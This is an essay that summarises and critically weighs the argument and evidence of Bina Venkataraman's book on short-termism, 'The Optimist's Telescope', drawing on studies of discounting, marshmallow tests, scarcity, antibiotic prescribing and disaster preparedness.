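# Bina Venkataraman's "The Optimist's Telescope": argument, evidence and reception

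## What the book argues

*The Optimist's Telescope: Thinking Ahead in a Reckless Age*, published by Riverhead Books in August 2019, is a non-fiction book about short-termism, which means giving up a larger later benefit, or accepting a larger later loss, for near-term results. Bina Venkataraman argues that people, companies and governments neglect long-term dangers even when they have had good warning. She thinks they could do better, because the neglect comes largely from what they measure, what they reward and what they fail to imagine.

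Venkataraman reported on science for *The New York Times* and *The Boston Globe* before joining the Obama White House, where she launched the Climate Data Initiative in 2014, according to the speaker profile for her TED talk, *The power to think ahead in a reckless age* (Venkataraman, 2019). As senior adviser for climate change innovation, she had to persuade corporate executives to plan for climate change, which Kaye calls no easy task in *Shape the things to come*. By 2019 she was directing global policy initiatives at the Broad Institute, a research centre of MIT and Harvard, and lecturing at MIT, the Boston broadcaster GBH reported.

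The title goes back to a 1920 remark by the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou. He thought our "telescopic faculty" is defective, so that a future pleasure looks smaller to us than an equal present one simply because it is further off. In a passage that appears in WWFM's *Looking At Earth's Future Through 'The Optimist's Telescope'* (2019), Venkataraman writes that this happens because we have to conjure the future in our minds but can feel a present want in the gut. Her telescope is a set of aids for seeing across time. She told a seminar at MIT that by optimism she means having choices, not believing that brighter days are coming (Knight Science Journalism, 2019).

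### Discounting, by people and by governments

Economists call the shrinkage that Pigou noticed discounting: counting a future gain or loss as worth less than the same gain or loss today. Some of it is reasonable, as Venkataraman grants in a podcast interview with Annie Duke, in *Your future self will thank you with Bina Venkataraman*. Money in hand can earn interest, and a promised payment may never come. The trouble starts with the shape of the discounting, which a simple formula can show:

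value today = amount / (1 + k × days)

A person might value a future sum by dividing it by 1 + kt, where t is the delay in days and k measures her impatience. If k is 0.01, she will take 100 dollars today over 120 dollars in 30 days, because the later sum is worth only 120 / 1.3, or about 92 dollars, to her now. If both payments are delayed by another 360 days, the 100 dollars are worth 100 / 4.6, or about 21.7, and the 120 dollars are worth 120 / 4.9, or about 24.5, so she prefers to wait for the larger sum. But once the 360 days have passed, she faces the first choice again and takes the 100 dollars. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. Present bias is the extra weight people give to the immediate moment, which makes them reverse their own earlier plans.

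Discounting at a constant exponential rate never produces the reversal. The value today is amount / (1 + r)^days, so adding 360 days to both dates divides both values by (1 + r)^360 and leaves their ranking unchanged. At 1% a day, for example, 120 dollars in 30 days is worth about 89 dollars today, less than 100 dollars now. With 360 days added, the 120 dollars is worth about 2.48 and the 100 dollars about 2.78, so a person who discounts at this rate still prefers the earlier sum and sticks to her plans, even though she is very impatient.

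Present bias gives the book a reason to help people that does not depend on anyone else's idea of what is good for them. The woman with the 120 dollars herself wanted to wait while the choice was still far off. Present bias also suggests a way to help, which is to attach an immediate reward to a long-term goal. Venkataraman calls this a "glitter bomb". Walker (2017) describes one example, a Michigan savings plan called Save to Win, which offered monthly cash prizes, many of them small and quick, because a chance at 25 dollars now catches people's attention more than 100 dollars of interest over several years.

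Governments also discount the future, and do so deliberately. When an agency judges a policy, it reduces future costs and benefits by a yearly percentage called the social discount rate. Over a century, the choice of rate largely determines the result. One million dollars of damage in 100 years counts as about 52,000 dollars today at a rate of 3% (1,000,000 / 1.03^100), about 370,000 at 1%, and about 1,150 at 7%. An agency using the 7% rate would therefore refuse to spend even 2,000 dollars now to prevent that damage.

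US agencies currently use the higher rates. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets the discount rates for analysing regulations in Circular A-4. According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, OMB replaced the old rates of 7% for investment and 3% for consumption with a uniform 2% in November 2023. It also let the rate fall further for effects in the distant future. OMB rescinded that version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 one, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, so the prescribed rates are again 3% and 7%. Two months later OMB's director, Vought (2025), restored the 1992 edition of the companion guide for federal programmes in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. For narrower questions, such as whether to lease or buy, agencies use forecasts of Treasury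 interest rates, which OMB (2026) puts at 3.4% for three years and 4.1% for thirty, including inflation.

Venkataraman objects to more than the size of the discount rate. In getAbstract's summary of the book, social discounting assumes that people will stay the same and that the relative value of rewards will hold constant, and it relies on a single figure to capture all the changes a community will face. This complaint is separate from the one about present bias, although the word "discounting" covers both. An agency that applies 3% every year is consistent and never reverses its plans. If it is wrong, it is wrong because it gives too little weight to people who will live a century from now, and experiments on impatience cannot settle whether it does. Defenders of the practice can reply that those people will probably be richer, and that money invested today would grow and could pay for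 the repairs.

### Why good warnings fail

The first step in Venkataraman's argument is that warnings are often good already, so better forecasts alone will not help much. This view reflects a disappointment in her White House work, which led her to the subject. She told Duke that she had started there a bit naively, thinking the job was to get climate data to people in a more useful form. Her team helped companies and non-profits build tools such as maps of where flood zones would lie in 15 years. But a politician facing an election, or an executive with a quarterly report due, could look at such a map and still do nothing. This is one official's recollection, and no one compared towns that had the maps with towns that did not.

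Venkataraman calls the result recklessness, meaning decisions made with information about future consequences but without good judgment about them. In his review, *The Optimist's Telescope* (2019) on DSHR's Blog, the digital archivist David Rosenthal quotes the thesis from her introduction and doubts that the information is available when an industry has spent decades obscuring it. So the argument applies best to hazards that nobody has much interest in hiding, like hurricanes.

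Venkataraman argues that people lack foresight, by which she means imagining several possible futures and acting on them, rather than predicting what is likely to happen. She recommends an exercise called prospective hindsight, in which a planning group assumes that some outcome has already occurred, such as the collapse of its project, and tries to explain why. The group does not have to estimate how likely the collapse is, and focuses instead on the consequences of its current choices.

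In her TED talk *The power to think ahead in a reckless age* (available in full on Amara), Venkataraman traces the failure of foresight to three mistakes.

The first is what we measure. Parents watch test scores, which may have little to do with a child's long-term curiosity, and investors watch quarterly profits. A more telling example from the book, recounted on DSHR's Blog, is the collapse of microfinance in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Lenders tracked the number of new loans and the default rate, and both looked excellent because borrowers were taking out new loans to pay off old ones. Venkataraman does not reject numerical targets altogether. According to LeadershipNow's *The Optimist's Telescope* (2019), she cites the political scientist Dan Honig, who finds them useful for a simple, concrete goal such as building a road but misleading for a complex one such as educating children.

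The book also argues that voters and shareholders celebrate leaders who clean up after a disaster but hardly notice those who prevent one. getAbstract reports the book's estimate that every dollar communities spend preparing for floods, hurricanes and earthquakes saves six dollars in recovery costs. If that is roughly right, the neglect of prevention is hard to explain as a sensible weighing of costs. A plausible explanation is that the people who would have to spend the money get too little credit for it.

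The third mistake is failing to imagine what could happen. When Ebola broke out in West Africa in 2014, health officials had early warning signs and tools that showed how the disease might spread. Venkataraman says in the talk that they failed to imagine it would, and the epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. She thinks people take most seriously the threats they can picture most vividly, so she wants warnings to include concrete detail.

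This third part of the diagnosis is the hardest to turn into a remedy. Vivid pictures of doom can backfire. In a WBUR interview republished by WWFM, Venkataraman told the host Meghna Chakrabarti that people who hear only that the world is ending tend to despair and may value the present even more. Her answer is to show people the choices that lead to different futures. But the scenario planner Peter Schwartz told her that people offered several scenarios tend to fix on the one they prefer and plan only for that. Imagination can make a neglected danger feel real, but what is easy to picture isn't necessarily likely, so someone still has to check the odds. Venkataraman herself says lotteries appeal to people because winning is easy to picture, since everyone has seen a winner on television.

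Finally, Venkataraman argues that short-termism is not simply human nature and that something can be done about it. She told Kaye that the people she met who wanted to plan ahead but could not were held back by their conditions. Part of her evidence is that people short of money develop a kind of tunnel vision for the present, which helps explain why the Indian borrowers took on too much debt. A shortage of time or attention seems to have a similar effect. Kent McIntosh and Erik Girvan, two University of Oregon professors who track discipline in schools, find that teachers make rash decisions at predictable moments, such as at the end of the day or after skipping lunch. Doctors who overprescribe antibiotics are also often short of time. In some versions of the marshmallow test, which asks small children to wait for a second treat, the children wait longer if they trust the adult.

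She states this conclusion more strongly in the talk than to Duke. In the talk, she says without qualification that the problem is how our communities, businesses and institutions are designed. She tells Duke that her research let her complicate the cynical view of human nature, or at least dispel it "to some degree". The weaker version is much easier to believe, and it fits better with her remark in the book that relying on mental shortcuts and gut feelings is human nature. Perhaps people will always use these shortcuts, but their surroundings determine the choices that result. That would be enough for her purposes, since a school can move a difficult decision to the morning without changing anyone's character.

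But the people who could do the redesigning face the same elections and quarterly reports as everybody else. Venkataraman recognizes this difficulty, and in an adapted excerpt from the book she calls voting and speaking up in one's community the most important of the choices open to us (Venkataraman, 2019). This relies heavily on voters, who suffer from short-termism too.

### Three parts and five lessons

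The book climbs from small groups to large ones. Its first part deals with the individual and the family, and takes up people who ignore hurricane warnings or struggle to save. The second turns to businesses and organisations, with chapters called "The quick fix" and "The glitter bomb" in the contents list of Venkataraman's *The optimist's telescope*, and it ranges over farming, fisheries, hospitals and investment firms. Communities and society fill the third, where she discusses the siting of the Fukushima reactors and a fight over building on a floodplain in South Carolina. In each part she pairs failures with people who managed to think ahead. A short coda draws five lessons, which she restates in *Bina Venkataraman Talks Future Goals & Forward Thinking*:

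1. Look beyond near-term targets. One investment firm in the book, when a share price falls, goes back to its original reasons for buying the share and asks whether they still hold. Venkataraman calls this a North Star tactic.
2. Stoke the imagination. Her tool here is the if-then plan: decide in advance what you will do when a particular temptation or setback arrives. She found professional poker players in Las Vegas doing this, as she told Francis, in *Short-Term Decision Making Is Destroying Us. Here's How to Truly Plan Ahead*, and she cites the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's research on such plans.
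3. Create immediate rewards for future goals. Glitter bombs such as prize-linked savings belong here, and so do the perennial grains described below.
4. Direct attention away from immediate urges. Where urgency rules, an organisation can build in a pause before the decision. Records like those of McIntosh and Girvan would tell a school when it needs one.
5. Demand and design better institutions. A country can appoint people to speak for future generations, as Finland has done with a parliamentary committee of 17 members. Catch shares, which give each fisherman a secure fraction of a fishery's total allowed catch, are another of her examples.

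The fifth tool has a mixed record, even by Venkataraman's account. Israel's parliament had a commission for future generations for only six years, and a French council led by the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau ended amid the controversy over nuclear tests in the Pacific. She concludes that such posts need protection from political manoeuvring, though this is hard to arrange.

Perennial grains illustrate the third lesson. Most grain crops are annuals, so farmers plough and replant every year, and the soil washes or blows away. Perennials stay in the ground, need little irrigation and hold the topsoil in place with roots that go down ten to twenty feet. Wes Jackson and a group of scientists in Kansas set out to breed such crops, and The Land Institute in Salina developed one called Kernza from a wild relative of wheat, as Grist reports. But a farmer who plants an unfamiliar grain takes the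 risk this year, while most of the benefit to the soil comes much later. So researchers from the institute and the University of Minnesota found buyers who would pay a premium, and with those buyers lined up, twenty farmers agreed to plant. Venkataraman compares this with George Washington Carver, who invented uses for the peanut so that poor Alabama sharecroppers could afford to grow a crop that restored their soil.

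The example illustrates the mechanism well on twenty farms, but it may not spread, because the premium depends on the grain being a speciality. If perennials replaced ordinary wheat, the premium would disappear and the crop would have to compete on yield. The scientists in the book knew this and were also working to raise yields. More recently, *Perennial grains* (Crews, Streit Krug and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people at The Land Institute, describes breeding advances in Kernza and perennial rice as a moonshot becoming reality. However, an article on perennial rice posted by The Land Institute describes Kernza as a grain for niche markets.

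### Which claims evidence could test

Much of the argument consists of causal claims that evidence could disprove. If vivid detail moves people more than odds do, people who get a vivid version of a forecast should prepare more than people who get the same forecast as odds. If patience depends on surroundings, similar people should wait longer when promises are reliable or money is less tight. Changes in what an organisation measures and rewards should change how far ahead it plans, and fisheries with catch shares should fare better than similar fisheries without them. Success stories alone cannot establish any of this, because an author who looks for people who thought ahead will find them whether or not their methods usually work. The claim that institutions cause "much" of the failure is harder to test because "much" is imprecise.

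The five lessons are advice that relies on the causal claims. Even if those claims are true, the advice could fail, because a tool that works may still cost too much, or nobody may be willing to adopt it.

Venkataraman makes a moral appeal to be "good ancestors". She bases it on a family heirloom, her great-grandfather's dilruba, a stringed instrument that she regards as hers only to look after. A shared heirloom is a resource, such as a forest or a fishery, that a group keeps in order to pass it on. Venkataraman would extend the idea to the atmosphere and the oceans, and she draws on the legal scholar Mary Wood, who proposes treating natural resources as a trust in which each generation is both trustee and beneficiary. Someone who accepts this will not value a forest using a discount rate of 3% a year, just as a family would not value the dilruba that way. But no experiment can show that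 we owe our descendants a forest, and a reader who thinks they would be better off with the money is not making a factual error.

Near the end of the talk, Venkataraman calls seeing ourselves as good ancestors the "single most powerful way" to reclaim foresight. This is a prediction about behaviour as well as an appeal, and it is a strong one because she ranks a change of self-image above every change in measures and rewards that she has just recommended. Her own examples give some reason to doubt it. She notes that shared heirlooms have come more easily to communities that are small or have kept their culture over time, and that it is hard to imagine them springing up often at the scale of a modern democracy.

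## What controlled experiments show about impatience and its remedies

### Broken promises and marshmallows

The claim that patience depends on surroundings is one of the easier parts of the book to test, because an experimenter can change a child's surroundings in a few minutes. Researchers usually use the marshmallow test, which the psychologist Walter Mischel developed at a preschool on the Stanford campus. According to a reader's summary on Goodreads, the book attributes how long a child waits for the second treat to trust in the adult's promise, though many people took it as a measure of willpower.

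In *Rational snacking*, Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013) tested this with 28 children, aged four and a half on average. Before any marshmallow appeared, a researcher gave each child a jar of worn crayons for an art project and offered to fetch a much better set. She had sealed the jar so tightly that every child waited. For half the children, chosen at random, she came back with the new supplies. She told the others that she had made a mistake and there weren't any. Then she did the same with stickers. The marshmallow test followed, with a limit of 15 minutes. The children who had seen her keep her word waited 12 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and the others 3 minutes and 2 seconds. Nine of the 14 children in the first group lasted the full time, compared with one of 14 in the second.

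Children were assigned to the broken promises at random, so a difference in self-control is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Bad mood doesn't seem to explain it either, because the two groups smiled and fidgeted about equally at the start of the wait. But the children had learned only that this particular woman could not be relied on to bring things from the next room. Kidd and colleagues suggest that a child who grows up with stolen toys and broken promises would learn the same lesson about the world in general, which is plausible but which they did not test.

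In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, Pesch and Koenig (2018) later repeated the art project with 75 children aged three and four and found the same effect, but smaller. Children who got what the researcher had promised waited 734 seconds on average, and those who got an apology waited 535, a gap of a little over three minutes compared with nine in the earlier experiment. A third group, whose researcher announced that she was saving the best supplies for herself and then brought something else, waited only 394 seconds. All three groups liked the researcher about equally, which makes it less likely that the children were punishing someone they disliked. *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?* describes a related online experiment in which five- and six-year-olds waited longer when a partner promised to wait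 too than when the partner sounded unsure.

The marshmallow test owes much of its fame to another finding, that patient children do better later. Among 35 of Mischel's preschoolers, waiting time had a correlation of 0.57 with later mathematics scores on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and 0.42 with verbal scores. Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018), in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, looked for the same link in a much larger group, focusing on 552 children whose mothers had no college degree. A child who waited one standard deviation longer at age four and a half scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on tests of reading and mathematics at 15. When the researchers compared children with similar families, homes and early abilities, the figure fell to 0.08. When they also accounted for the children's skills and behaviour at the time of the test, it fell to 0.05, which they could not distinguish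 from zero.

The last figure, 0.05, estimates the likely benefit of a programme that teaches children to wait and changes nothing else about them. If patience grows along with general ability, holding ability constant also removes some of the variation in patience. Watts and colleagues also found that most of the difference lay between children who gave in within 20 seconds and everyone else, so children who lasted seven minutes did hardly better than those who lasted one.

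At 26, people in this larger group who had waited longer as children had slightly more education and a lower body mass index, but most of these differences disappeared after similar adjustments. Their waiting times did not predict their earnings or debts. Mischel also helped follow the Stanford preschoolers into their forties. UCLA Anderson Review's *New Study Disavows Marshmallow Test's Predictive Powers* reports that their waiting times did not predict about a dozen outcomes, including net worth, high-interest debt and smoking.

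These results partly support Venkataraman, since they undermine the idea that some people are born patient and prosper because of it. But they also make the marshmallow test weaker evidence for her wider argument. If how long a child waits for a sweet at four predicts so little about how that person handles money at 40, then an experiment that makes children wait longer may show little about how to make adults save or prepare for floods.

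### Scarcity and the Indian borrowers

To explain impatience in adults, Venkataraman relies on research into scarcity by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir. They argue that a shortage of money makes people concentrate on the shortage and neglect other things, an effect they call tunneling. Venkataraman uses this work to explain the Indian borrowers' debts and the teachers' rash decisions. In a passage that DSHR's Blog quotes, she also uses it to explain why the poorest families have more trouble heeding hurricane forecasts.

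Mullainathan and Shafir tested the idea with Anuj Shah in 2012, using a computer game called Angry Blueberries in which players fired blueberries at targets over a series of levels. "Rich" players had 150 shots, or 15 a level, and "poor" players had 30, or three a level. Some players could borrow shots once they ran out, but each extra shot took two from their total budget. Poor players aimed for longer and borrowed shots worth 24% of their budget, compared with 2% for rich players. Borrowing also hurt the poor players. Those who could borrow scored 1.77 points a shot, compared with 2.31 for those who could not. The three researchers concluded that scarcity had drawn the players' attention to the current level and away from the shots they would lose by borrowing.

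That conclusion is now in serious doubt. In *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* (September 2026), tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan counted how often each group in the original data had a chance to borrow. Poor players ran out of shots with targets still standing on 45% of levels, and rich players on 2%. Rich players always borrowed when they had the chance, and poor players did so 69% of the time. The poor therefore borrowed on roughly 31% of levels (0.69 × 45%) and the rich on 2%, even though the poor were, if anything, less inclined to borrow when they could. Although poor players aimed for longer, they scored no better than rich players over the first three shots of a level, which both groups could take.

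Only 40% of the rich players ever faced the choice, and they may have been unusual, which weakens this comparison. The researchers ran a new version in which everyone got the same ten offers to give up shots now for insurance against losing points later. Eight were worth taking and two were scams. If scarcity made people neglect the future, the poor should have passed up more of the good offers. The poor bought 4.74 of the eight on average and the rich 4.92, a difference that chance could easily explain. The poor also fell for the scams less often.

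In an earlier and broader check, *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research* (2021), O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues chose 20 experiments that they could rerun online from papers citing the 2012 work, and repeated them with samples two and a half times the original size. All 20 had originally found a significant effect. Four did so again, and in six the effect pointed the other way. In three of the four successful replications, researchers made people feel short of money and then asked them to make a financial or consumer choice. Effects on thinking ability and well-being mostly failed to appear, which weakens the case for extending the theory beyond money to situations such as a teacher being tired in the afternoon.

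Asking people online to think about being poor is a weak substitute for poverty, though, and O'Donnell and colleagues did not repeat the field studies, which reported some of the largest effects. The claim that money worries use up mental capacity is also separate from tunneling and may be true even if tunneling is not. *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences*, a 2026 paper, lists it as a separate hypothesis, which predicts that the strain makes people discount the future more heavily, but notes that reviews find the evidence on scarcity and decisions inconsistent.

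The newer reading of the blueberry game suits Venkataraman's emphasis on conditions better than the one she used. A woman in Andhra Pradesh whose lender offers another loan whenever an old one falls due faces the choice to borrow far more often than a richer neighbour. She can end up deep in debt even if her thinking is no narrower than the neighbour's. The remedy would then be to change what lenders offer and count, and a campaign to make borrowers more attentive would probably achieve little. No one has tested either account on the Indian borrowers.

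### Letters, avatars and imagined futures

Venkataraman also recommends exercises that make the future easier to picture. She told Kaye that people can write letters to their future selves and their grandchildren, and that virtual reality can show them their own old age or the death of a coral reef. The book describes a simpler exercise, an annual gathering where people read out obituaries they have written for themselves.

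In 2011, the psychologist Hal Hershfield and colleagues tested whether seeing an older version of oneself encourages saving. Volunteers wearing a virtual-reality headset looked into a virtual mirror and saw either their present face or a digitally aged one. They then imagined receiving 1,000 dollars and divided it among several uses. Those who saw the aged face put about 172 dollars into retirement savings, while the others put in about 80. The difference is large, but the money was imaginary and the volunteers made their decision almost immediately after seeing the face. Real savers have to make the same decision every month, usually without such a prompt.

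Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) included a letter to the future in a much larger trial, which tested 11 short exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries to see which would strengthen concern about climate change. For the letter, participants wrote to a child who would read it as an adult, and described what they were doing now to keep the planet habitable. This exercise raised support for climate policies the most, by 2.6 percentage points. Participants could also have real trees planted by doing a tedious task, picking out numbers on a screen. None of the exercises made them do more of this task, and several made them do less.

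An effect of 2.6 points is small for one person, but the letter takes little effort, and policy support is arguably the outcome Venkataraman should care about most, given how much weight she puts on voting. The effect would be worth having if it lasted until an election, but the researchers measured it within the same session, so they could not tell whether it would. The exercises also had little effect on people who already doubted climate change. Venkataraman is more hopeful about such people in the book's coda, where she cites work by Paul Bain and colleagues, who found that even deniers would support cutting emissions if they heard that it would lead to a more considerate society or to economic and technological progress. The two results may not conflict, because Bain's approach offers doubters a future they already want without trying to change their minds about climate change.

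### Prizes for savers

Glitter bombs offer an immediate reward, so no one has to imagine the future. The book's largest example is Britain's Premium Bonds, which the government introduced in 1956. Savers accept a lower guaranteed return than on comparable government bonds in exchange for entry into monthly draws for cash prizes. According to the book, between 22% and 40% of UK citizens have held the bonds at any given time.

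Whether prize bonds remedy short-termism depends on what buyers would otherwise have done with the money, not just on how popular the bonds are. Someone who buys a bond instead of a lottery ticket keeps the stake and is clearly better off, but someone who moves money from an ordinary savings account saves nothing extra and swaps steady interest for a small chance of a prize. Venkataraman cites research by the economist Peter Tufano, which found that people typically save in such schemes instead of gambling, not instead of saving elsewhere. But people who choose prize bonds differ from people who don't, and records of their behaviour cannot show what they would have done without the bonds.

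Kadir Atalay and colleagues (2014) asked Americans online to divide a sum between spending now, lottery tickets and saving, then added a savings account with prizes to the options. Total saving rose by 12 percentage points on average. The money came from both lottery tickets and immediate spending, and the effect was strongest among people who reported the least savings. The result supports Tufano's argument and is one of the better results for any of the book's remedies. But participants were dividing a small sum that the experimenters supplied, whereas a household has to find the money each month and can buy lottery tickets as well as save.

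### Antibiotics and the doctor's peers

Antibiotic prescribing is a better test, because researchers have randomised working doctors and counted real prescriptions. A few bacteria in a large population may carry a gene that lets them survive a drug. A course of antibiotics kills the rest and leaves the survivors room to multiply, and some of them can pass the gene on to other species. Each prescription therefore makes the drug slightly less useful to later patients, most of whom the doctor will never meet. Treating pneumonia justifies this harm. But viruses cause most coughs and colds, and antibiotics do not work against viruses. The patient may still want a prescription, and writing one takes less time than explaining why not.

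Venkataraman told Kaye that a British campaign to reduce antibiotic prescribing was "hugely successful" simply because it showed doctors how they compared with their peers. Michael Hallsworth and colleagues (2016) ran the trial in England. They picked 1,581 general practices from the heaviest fifth of prescribers in each area and randomly assigned half to get a letter in which the chief medical officer told doctors that their practice prescribed more antibiotics than 80% of practices nearby. Over the next six months, those practices dispensed 127.0 antibiotic items per 1,000 people, compared with 131.3 at the practices that got no letter. The researchers also tested material aimed at patients on the same practices, and it made no detectable difference.

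The 3.3% reduction is not huge, but it is impressive for a letter. The researchers estimated that the letters prevented 73,406 prescription items, or about 23 for each of the 3,227 doctors they wrote to. They counted all antibiotics, so the result does not show how many of those prescriptions were unnecessary.

An American trial by Daniella Meeker and colleagues (2016) dealt with that problem. It looked only at respiratory infections for which the guidelines advise against antibiotics. The researchers worked with 248 clinicians in 47 practices around Boston and Los Angeles, and tried three measures for 18 months. One showed a list of other treatments on screen when a clinician went to prescribe. Another required the clinician to type a justification into the patient's record. The third was a regular email telling clinicians whether they were among the "top performers" (those with the fewest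 inappropriate prescriptions). Jeffrey Linder and colleagues (2017) then checked the same practices a year after the measures had stopped.

| Share of these visits that ended in an antibiotic | At the start | After 18 months | A year after the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 24.1% | 13.1% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 10.2% |
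| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 6.3% |

Prescribing fell by almost half even in practices that got none of the measures, perhaps because every clinician had taken a short course on the guidelines and knew their prescribing was being monitored. A hospital that tried the emails without a comparison group would have credited them with the whole fall. Compared with the untreated practices, the justifications reduced prescribing by a further 7.0 percentage points and the peer comparisons by a further 5.2. The effect of the suggested alternatives could have been due to chance.

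The two interventions that worked had different results in the year after they ended. Once clinicians no longer had to justify themselves, their antibiotic prescribing rate climbed most of the way back to that of the untreated practices. The peer-comparison group's rate rose too, but stayed clearly lower. Perhaps the emails changed what clinicians thought a good doctor does, whereas the justification box was only a nuisance. The trial did not test that explanation, and a year is short compared with the decades over which resistance builds up.

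The book also describes a more thorough method used in hospitals, in which a colleague goes over a doubtful prescription in person with the doctor who wrote it. Venkataraman reports that this works but takes a lot of time and legwork, and that even hospitals with a dedicated antibiotics team lack the resources to do it everywhere all year. Letters and emails avoid most of that work, though someone still has to collect the figures and keep sending them, as the researchers did in the trials. Randomly assigning doctors to get an email cannot show whether a health service would keep paying for this from its own budget, for the sake of patients who are not yet ill, because that depends on the institution.

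## What case histories and records show about disasters, fisheries and companies

### Disasters

Tsunamis can't be randomly assigned, as letters to English doctors were, so Venkataraman relies on case histories for the decisions of large institutions. One of her best compares two nuclear plants on Japan's north-east coast. The earthquake of 11 March 2011 began 80 km from the Onagawa plant and 150 km from Fukushima Daiichi, and its tsunami reached about 13 metres at both, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). Three reactors melted down at Fukushima. Onagawa's shut down safely, and people from the town took refuge in the plant. In her talk on Amara, Venkataraman credits one engineer, Yanosuke Hirai, who fought in the 1960s to build Onagawa higher and farther from the sea. He knew that a tsunami had flooded his hometown shrine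 in 869.

The two plants are well matched for a comparison of this kind. *Culture of safety can make or break nuclear power plants* (The Japan Times, 2014) points out that they had the same type of reactor, similar dates of operation and the same regulator. Their owners also started with nearly the same forecast. *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant*, by Tohoku Electric engineers Sasagawa and Hirata (2012), reports that the company, which owns Onagawa, first expected a tsunami of about 3 metres. TEPCO, which owns Fukushima Daiichi, assumed 3.1 metres. But Tohoku Electric built at 14.8 metres, while TEPCO put the four reactors it later lost at 10. Both forecasts were badly wrong, but only Tohoku Electric had left room for that. This illustrates the book's distinction between forecast and foresight.

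Accounts differ on whether one man deserves the credit. In *'Sense of duty' prevented another Fukushima nuclear disaster*, which relays a Japanese newspaper profile, Hirai alone pushed for 14.8 metres while colleagues thought 12 would be enough. Sasagawa and Hirata don't mention him. In their account, the company already favoured about 15 metres and asked a committee of nine experts, who discussed the flood of 869 and agreed. Both accounts could be partly true, but they suggest different lessons, because a company can appoint a committee more easily than it can find someone like Hirai. Onagawa was also lucky that one of its five outside power lines survived the earthquake, while Fukushima Daiichi lost all of its lines.

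TEPCO also knew about the 869 tsunami, but that knowledge did not lead it to build new protection. In 2008 its analysts modelled the tsunami, along with a large earthquake that government scientists thought possible, and got waves of up to 10.2 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, with water running up to 15.7 metres on part of the site. The company responded by asking for more studies. Its staff later explained that they had no record of such large earthquakes off Fukushima. The National Research Council committee found the lack of urgency puzzling, because TEPCO was acting on new information about earthquakes at the same time.

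In the talk, Venkataraman blames the slow response to Ebola in 2014 on a failure of imagination. But in a passage from the book quoted on DSHR's Blog, she writes that leaders of the World Health Organization (WHO) knew of the danger months before they declared an emergency, and worried about harming the economies of the affected countries. Internal emails support the book's version. By early June the outbreak was the deadliest ever recorded, yet WHO waited until August, partly for political reasons, the Associated Press reported in *Emails* (2015). One June memo warned that affected countries might see a declaration as a "hostile act". A WHO spokeswoman denied that politics played any role, according to CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*. If the emails reflect what officials thought, more vivid warnings would probably have changed little, because the officials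 could already picture the epidemic, but raising the alarm would have brought them immediate trouble.

Venkataraman knew how all these stories ended when she chose them, which weakens them as evidence. Suppose twenty engineers each insist on expensive protection against a different rare disaster, and one of the disasters happens. Writers will cover that engineer and ignore the other nineteen, who may have been just as wise or may have wasted a lot of money. To find out whether remembering old disasters saves lives, we would need to count the places that remembered them and were still destroyed.

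The book gives some idea of the total for Japan's tsunami stones. Of hundreds of stones that mark past tsunamis, Venkataraman finds two that people heeded centuries later, both in small villages where families and schools passed the warning on. The best-known village of this kind is Aneyoshi, where a stone tells people not to build below it. The Long Now Foundation's *Centuries old tsunami warnings carved in stone* reports that a 12-year-old there said the children study the markers in school. But by 2011 Aneyoshi had obeyed its stone for only about 80 years. Metoki (2026), in *A Study of Modern Tsunami Monuments Located in Iwate Prefecture*, catalogues more than 250 monuments in that prefecture and knows of none in the region that clearly predates the modern era. Eighty years is still impressive, but a grandparent could remember most of that period.

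Survey evidence also favours family talk over stone monuments. Sato and Imamura (2020), in *Tsunami Disaster Tradition before the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake*, analysed answers from 357 surviving households in the city of Rikuzentakada. The odds of having evacuated were about twice as high for people whose families had talked about disasters, and 2.6 times as high for those who knew about the tsunami of 1933. Knowing about a stone monument made no detectable difference. In neighbouring Kesennuma, with 981 replies, they found no link between knowledge of past tsunamis and evacuation. The survey reached only survivors, so it omits people who knew the stories but died.

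A full record makes it easier to check Venkataraman's claim that voters reward rescue and ignore prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the presidential vote in US counties from 1988 to 2004. Where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points. Spending on preparedness won it no votes. In line with these incentives, the government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

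They also estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness reduced damage by about 7.37 dollars over one four-year election cycle. They divided this benefit by about 1.47 for each further cycle, because protection wears out and money could earn interest elsewhere. Adding up all the future cycles gives 7.37 / 0.47, or roughly 15 dollars. This is an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project would probably save less. Still, the book's figure of six dollars looks reasonable by comparison and falls within the 4 to 15 dollars that the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* attributes to experts.

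The voting result supports Venkataraman's complaint about rewards, but it is weaker evidence that voters are short-sighted. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals. Voters gave no more credit for clearing a town's debris after a disaster than for protecting the town beforehand. Relief in the last year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, so Healy and Malhotra doubted that short-sightedness was the explanation.

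Perhaps voters don't hear about disaster prevention. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked 2,932 Americans whether prevention or relief should come first, and 69% chose prevention while 20% chose relief. Most kept that preference after reading arguments for the other side. Survey respondents don't have to pay for the prevention they favour, but ballot measures to fund it passed as often as other measures. If Gilens and colleagues are right, a mayor who builds a flood wall needs to publicise it, but doesn't first need to persuade voters to care about the long term.

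### Fisheries

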